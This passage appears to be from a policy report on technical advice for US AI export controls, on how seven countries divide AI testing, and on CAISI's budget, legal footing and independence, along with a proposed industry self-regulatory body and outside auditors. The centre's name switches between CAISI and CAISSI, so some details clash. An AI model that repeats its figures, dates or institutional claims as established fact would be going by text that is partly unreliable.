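| Informal advice | 2 days | Nothing about the advice | Nobody with a record to check |
| Mandatory consultation | About 10 days | Usually nothing | Congress and auditors, later |
| Published finding | 3 weeks, or at once with a temporary control | The finding and most of the answer | Anyone, except on secret points |
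| Veto | Possibly months | Depends on the law | Unclear, because two agencies share the decision |

The veto is the worst of these options. It would make NIST a regulator, and companies would lobby it as one. It might not give NIST much power, because the Secretary of Commerce could tell NIST's director to approve the rule. BIS could also avoid the veto by writing a vague rule with no threshold, which would leave NIST with nothing to measure and exporters worse off.

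Published findings seem best for general rules, which can last for years and affect many companies. In an emergency, BIS could consult NIST privately and publish the finding after the control took effect. In June, McCaul (2026) proposed a similar arrangement in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. Eight technical advisory committees would advise on subjects including thresholds and whether controls were working, and would report to Congress at least once a year. An is-informed letter would lapse within 60 days after the Commerce Department issued a licence under it, unless the department published the letter or a regulation setting out its terms. But the department could still ignore the committees, because the amendment wouldn't require it to answer them.

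Whatever NIST's role, officials should tell it about a proposed control early. *Advice to the US Dept of Commerce*, from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, recommended that officials consider alternatives before they start defining a control. In the hacking example, NIST's finding about the foreign model would be most useful then. Once BIS has drafted the rule and told the Secretary about it, officials are more likely to correct the time limit than to abandon the control.

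### What would show that advice improves controls

The government has produced little evidence on whether export controls work, let alone whether technical advice improves them. Wolf told the commission that BIS lacked the resources to evaluate properly how effective most of its controls were, and asked Congress to fund an office that would.

Researchers could most easily test whether advice makes a rule clearer. They could give 40 export specialists descriptions of 20 products and ask which ones need a licence. Half would use BIS's original draft and half a version revised with NIST's help. If the first group gave the intended answer 70% of the time and the second group 85%, the advice would have made the rule easier to follow. The study might take a few weeks. It wouldn't show that the rule made anyone safer, because exporters can understand a rule that controls the wrong product.

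Comparing forecasts would show whether NIST knows something that BIS doesn't. Before each control, both could estimate the chance that a foreign substitute will be on sale within two years. Suppose NIST says 80%, BIS says 40% and a substitute appears. The squared error is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 for NIST and (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36 for BIS. The adviser with the lower average error over many controls is the better forecaster. Collecting enough cases could take a long time, because BIS lists only 47 controls under section 1758 since 2019.

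It would be hardest to show that advice improves security. Officials would probably ask for help with the most difficult controls, so those controls might fail more often than others even if the advice was good. BIS could avoid this bias by randomly choosing which of its less urgent draft rules received a full NIST review. It would then compare how often it had to correct the rules in each group, how many sales American companies lost and whether the restricted buyers found substitutes. With only a few rules a year, the experiment might take a decade to give a clear answer.

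The evidence so far is mostly anecdotal. An outside engineer might have predicted that Nvidia would design the H800 chip around BIS's 2022 limits, but BIS's own engineers might have predicted it too, and the public record doesn't show whether anyone warned the officials who chose the limits. In 2021, NSCAI recommended that the government study how its existing controls on chipmaking equipment had affected China's industry before considering new ones. In 2024, Wolf was still asking for an office to do that kind of work.

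## Choosing which body does the work, with what money and independence

Officials who want technical advice about AI also have to decide who should employ the advisers. The United States put its frontier AI testing centre inside its metrology institute, but most other countries with such a centre built it separately and gave their metrology institute a smaller role.

### How seven countries divide the work

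| Country | Measurement | Documentary standards | Tests of advanced AI | Cybersecurity advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NIST | ANSI and private committees | CAISSI, within NIST | NSA and CISA |
| Britain | National Physical Laboratory | British Standards Institution | AI Security Institute (AISI) | National Cyber Security Centre |
| France | LNE | AFNOR | INESIA, a network that includes LNE | ANSSI |
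| Germany | PTB | DIN | Represented through the EU's AI Office | Federal Office for Information Security |
| Japan | NMIJ | Japanese Industrial Standards Committee | Japan AI Safety Institute | National Cybersecurity Office |
| South Korea | KRISS | KATS | Korea AI Safety Institute | National Intelligence Service |
| China | National Institute of Metrology | Standardization Administration, with CESI for electronics | Several institutes, including CAICT | Cyberspace Administration |

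Britain separates measurement from AI testing most clearly. AISI belongs to the technology ministry and concentrates on frontier models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of its tests. This separation keeps the National Physical Laboratory out of arguments about AI, but it also puts the government's measurement specialists and AI testers in different organisations.

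France took a middle course when its government set up INESIA in early 2025. INESIA has no legal existence of its own. It coordinates the metrology institute LNE, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, and PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms. That year French testers joined an international exercise to test AI models in ten languages.

Germany's institutes focus more on products and the EU AI Act. In late 2025 DIN and its European counterparts invited comments on prEN 18286, a draft standard for the quality management systems that the Act requires of some AI providers.

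In Japan and South Korea, the metrology institutes and AI safety institutes have different parent bodies. Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency hosts the safety institute that tested GLM-5.3. South Korea's safety institute is part of ETRI, an electronics research institute, and contributed to the same ten-language exercise as France. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for the institute, whereas no legislation mentions CAISSI.

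China relies more on compulsory standards. CESI, the electronics standardization institute, runs the secretariat of the committee behind a mandatory standard for labelling AI-generated content, which took effect in September 2025. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry, launched an initiative in July 2026 that asked organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and evaluation capacity.

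Nobody has compared the quality of the results under these arrangements. The American arrangement makes it easy for AI testers to consult specialists in uncertainty, as they did for the statistical methods in AI 800-3. It also means that if people come to see CAISI's model assessments as political, they may start to doubt NIST's older work.

### The network of government testers

The international network that links these testers began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" as CAISI had six months earlier. The new name describes its work fairly well, since its members have agreed on practices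 for running tests but not on how safe a model must be.

The members have different reasons for taking part. NIST says that American participation should promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". A government that wants only a reliable test may not share all of these aims.

A metrology institute can bring the network a long-established way of checking laboratories against each other. Several laboratories measure the same object, and each reports a result with its uncertainty. For two laboratories, a common check is

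E = (x₁ − x₂) / √(U₁² + U₂²)

where x₁ and x₂ are the results and U₁ and U₂ are the half-widths of their 95% intervals. If E is above 1 or below −1, chance is an unlikely explanation for the disagreement.

Suppose institutes in Singapore and Canada run the same 200 questions on the same model. Singapore reports 74% ± 2 and Canada 70% ± 2. E is 4/√8, or about 1.4, so the institutes should look for a difference in their prompts, budgets or software. They should use the intervals for benchmark accuracy, because the wider ones for generalized accuracy might hide the problem.

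The ten-language exercise was a step towards this kind of comparison. Testers gave two open models more than 6,000 translated prompts, and both people and an AI model marked the answers. But each language needed its own human annotators, so a low score in one language might have come from the model, the translation or stricter marking. To separate these causes, the institutes would also have to mark each other's transcripts.

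Metrology institutes also have a channel to China that the network lacks. NIST and China's National Institute of Metrology both take part in comparisons under an international agreement to recognise each other's measurements. The agreement doesn't cover AI, and neither government is likely to hand over its tests for dangerous capabilities. The two institutes could more plausibly compare methods on something harmless, such as a model's translation accuracy. Without such cooperation, the world may end up with two sets of institutions, since 29 countries have signed the agreement for the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed.

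### Money and staff

For the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on 30 September, Congress gave NIST at least $55 million for AI research and measurement. According to Federal Budget IQ, up to $10 million was for CAISI. The budget that NIST submitted for 2027 and the presentation by Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, provide more detail:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
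| NIST's AI funding | $51.0 million | $56.0 million | $73.0 million |
| Positions in AI | 81 | 93 | 127 |
| Full-time equivalent staff in AI | 67 | 82 | 111 |
| CAISI's share of AI funding | not listed | about $11 million | $27 million |
| All NIST laboratory programmes | $857.2 million | $843.9 million | $729.2 million |

Gates and Szakal report $28 million for CAISI in 2027 instead of $27 million. They probably counted the increase from the 2026 figure of $56 million, whereas the increase in the budget starts from a base that already included higher running costs.

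The administration asked for 30% more for AI and 14% less for NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole. Quantum science would lose 32% and biotechnology 35%. CAISI could test more models, but NIST would have less money for measurement science, which is the main reason to put a testing centre there.

With the extra $16 million, NIST planned to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 instead of four. It would add 34 positions, including five evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in cyber offence. The technical posts would pay about $144,000 to $169,000 a year. AI companies can offer experienced researchers several times as much.

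NIST has also had trouble using its existing money. In 2025 it committed only $38.2 million of its $51 million for AI, and its AI staffing was equivalent to 67 full-time employees in 81 positions. Cuts elsewhere in the agency probably made this harder. By May 2025, NIST had lost about 420 employees through voluntary departures and reductions in probationary staff. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, had left that February.

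Britain's AISI reported funding of £66 million a year in 2025, or nearly $90 million, which is about eight times CAISI's 2026 budget. The comparison is a little unfair to CAISI, because it can borrow experts from other agencies through its TRAINS taskforce, and because AISI also spends money on research into making models safer. Even so, AISI had more than 100 technical staff, which exceeds the number of positions NIST had for all its AI work.

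People in both Congress and the White House support spending more on CAISI. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told a House hearing in January that it could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). The think tank IFP argues that the government could build the capacity it needs for the price of one F-35A fighter. IFP suggests a larger appropriation, money from elsewhere in the Commerce Department and a NIST Foundation to pay for recruitment and industry partnerships. The foundation would need strict rules about donors, because AI developers would have the money and a motive to donate.

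CAISI's budget for 2027 is still unsettled, although the fiscal year began in October. House appropriators proposed $1.3 billion for NIST, including $275 million for projects chosen by members of Congress. The Senate bill would provide $1.1 billion for NIST and $414 million for BIS, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The BIS figure is about 15 times what the administration requested for CAISI. A temporary funding law expires on 11 December, and negotiations are continuing, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Agencies usually can't start new programmes under temporary funding, so NIST can't count on filling the 34 positions soon.

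### Bills to make the centre permanent

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would give CAISI a legal basis and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire.

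Congress appropriates less than it authorises for many programmes, so it could authorise $20 million for the centre and then appropriate only $10 million. The legal basis would still matter, because a Commerce Secretary could no longer abolish the centre by announcement.

The full House does not seem to have voted on the bill, which will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. A sponsor would then have to introduce it again.

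Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, also included the centre in a broader draft bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the draft's most disputed element, a three-year block on state AI laws. Including the centre might help the larger bill attract votes, but the centre, which has unanimous committee support, would then depend on the outcome of a much harder argument about the powers of the states.

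### What protects a tester's independence

A government tester can come under pressure from the companies whose models it examines and from the officials it works for. Some protections help against only one of these pressures.

A publication rule would help stop both companies and ministers from quietly burying bad results. It might require the tester to publish a summary of every evaluation within 90 days of a model's release, leaving out only secret or dangerous details. NIST has no such rule for CAISI. According to a NIST presentation, its agreements with developers provide for "confidential sharing of evaluation results". The budget's target of eight reports is a weak substitute, because CAISI could meet it entirely with reports on Chinese models.

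CAISI lacks the secure legal basis that NIST has, and officials have already renamed and redirected it without a vote in Congress. A statute establishing the centre would provide more protection if it also gave the director a fixed term and allowed dismissal only for a stated cause. Otherwise, a Secretary who disliked a finding could still replace the director.

CAISSI's money comes from Congress, so no developer can cut its budget, but setting that budget every year exposes it to politics. The 2027 budget request includes $5 million for research and evaluations "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". A tester can measure whether a model refuses to discuss a subject, but it shouldn't have a duty to promote the models that do well. Funding for several years at a time would make it harder for officials to punish an unwelcome report.

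Companies can also apply pressure without using money. Their usual terms of service restrict attempts to break a model's safeguards, so CAISI's agreements include a waiver. A developer that withdrew from its agreement could make testing harder even after a model was on sale. Congress could fix this by giving government testers a legal right to probe any model available to the public.

NIST does best on conflicts of interest among its staff. Federal law makes it a crime for employees to work on matters that affect their own financial interests, including matters involving a company they are negotiating a job with. An evaluator with a large stake in Anthropic would normally have to sell it or stay out of tests of Claude. Ethics rules also generally bar new employees for a year from working on matters involving a former employer. But an evaluator may go easy on a company in the hope of working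 there later, and the law can do little about that until job negotiations begin.

None of these staff rules protects evaluators from their own government. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, giving the White House a more direct line to the centre. The report called CAISSI an independent division of the Commerce Department, which overstates its independence because it has no legal protection from the Secretary. The White House has good reasons to want test results quickly, but an informal arrangement leaves no record of whether an official asked to see a result or asked to change it. CAISSI could reduce this risk by logging these contacts and finalising its methods and conclusions before anyone outside the centre sees a draft.

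On these tests, NIST is fairly well protected from companies, while CAISSI has little protection from politicians. Britain's AISI has a larger budget but no stronger legal protection, since it is part of a ministry and answers to a minister.

### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, after meeting the leaders of large AI companies. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads it. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

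The Force has the seniority that CAISI lacks. Its members could settle disputes between agencies, and if a test showed that a model could disable power stations, they could bring the intelligence agencies, the Treasury and the company together the same day. Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether the June order's process for early access would connect to CAISI's testing or run alongside it. Someone with authority over all the agencies involved needs to decide which it will be.

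The Force would be poorly suited to running the tests. Its best-known members are political appointees, who would find it awkward to publish evidence that a policy they defend had failed. The White House has few technical staff to lend them. The House Science Committee (2026) put the 2026 budget of the President's science office at $8 million, which is less than CAISI's. A future president could also disband the Force and discard any record of how it had compared one year's models with the next. It makes more sense for the Force to ask questions and act on the answers while CAISI chooses the methods and writes the findings.

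### An industry self-regulatory body

The White House AI task force is also considering a larger role for companies. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. One model is FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American stockbrokers, which Clayton knows from chairing its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA's members fund it, and it writes rules, examines firms and can fine or expel them.

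A similar body for AI could pay salaries that NIST can't, and its staff would know how the companies build their models. It could update a rule in weeks. It might also get better access, since a developer may be more willing to disclose a failed safeguard to fellow engineers than to a government that has already restricted a rival's products.

A voluntary club would lack FINRA's compulsory membership and government oversight. Most stockbrokers must join FINRA to do business with the public, and the SEC reviews its rules and can overturn its penalties. An AI developer that disliked a voluntary club's finding could leave. Suppose the club has a budget of $100 million, and six companies pay in proportion to their revenue. If the largest earns half the total revenue, it pays $50 million, and its threat to leave would be hard to ignore. Large members could also write rules that they already meet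 and that a smaller competitor can't afford to follow.

Congress could fix much of this by making membership compulsory for frontier developers and giving a public agency the power to reject the body's rules. NIST could then supply the test methods without enforcing the rules. Without these changes, the body might still help developers share information about incidents, but officials shouldn't treat its approval of a model as an independent test.

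### Outside auditors

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July that Obernolte also sponsors, would rely on independent auditors instead. It would require developers to undergo audits, report incidents and assess catastrophic risk, with duties that vary with company size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised generally agreed that independent evaluation had to extend beyond government AI safety institutes.

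Several auditors could be checked against one another, and a political appointee could not silence them all. The Federation of American Scientists warns against accepting AI's outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence", and that applies to a single trusted laboratory as much as to a company. Organisations outside government already have the skills needed. CAISI has agreements with the evaluator METR, the research organisation RAND and Carnegie Mellon University, some of which give it access to private benchmarks.

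However, if a developer chooses and pays its own auditor, a strict auditor may lose the contract to a lenient one. NIST already accredits laboratories in other fields, and it could accredit AI auditors by checking their methods and giving them all the same model to test. A public body could then assign an accredited auditor to each developer at a fixed fee, so that no auditor would gain by being lenient.
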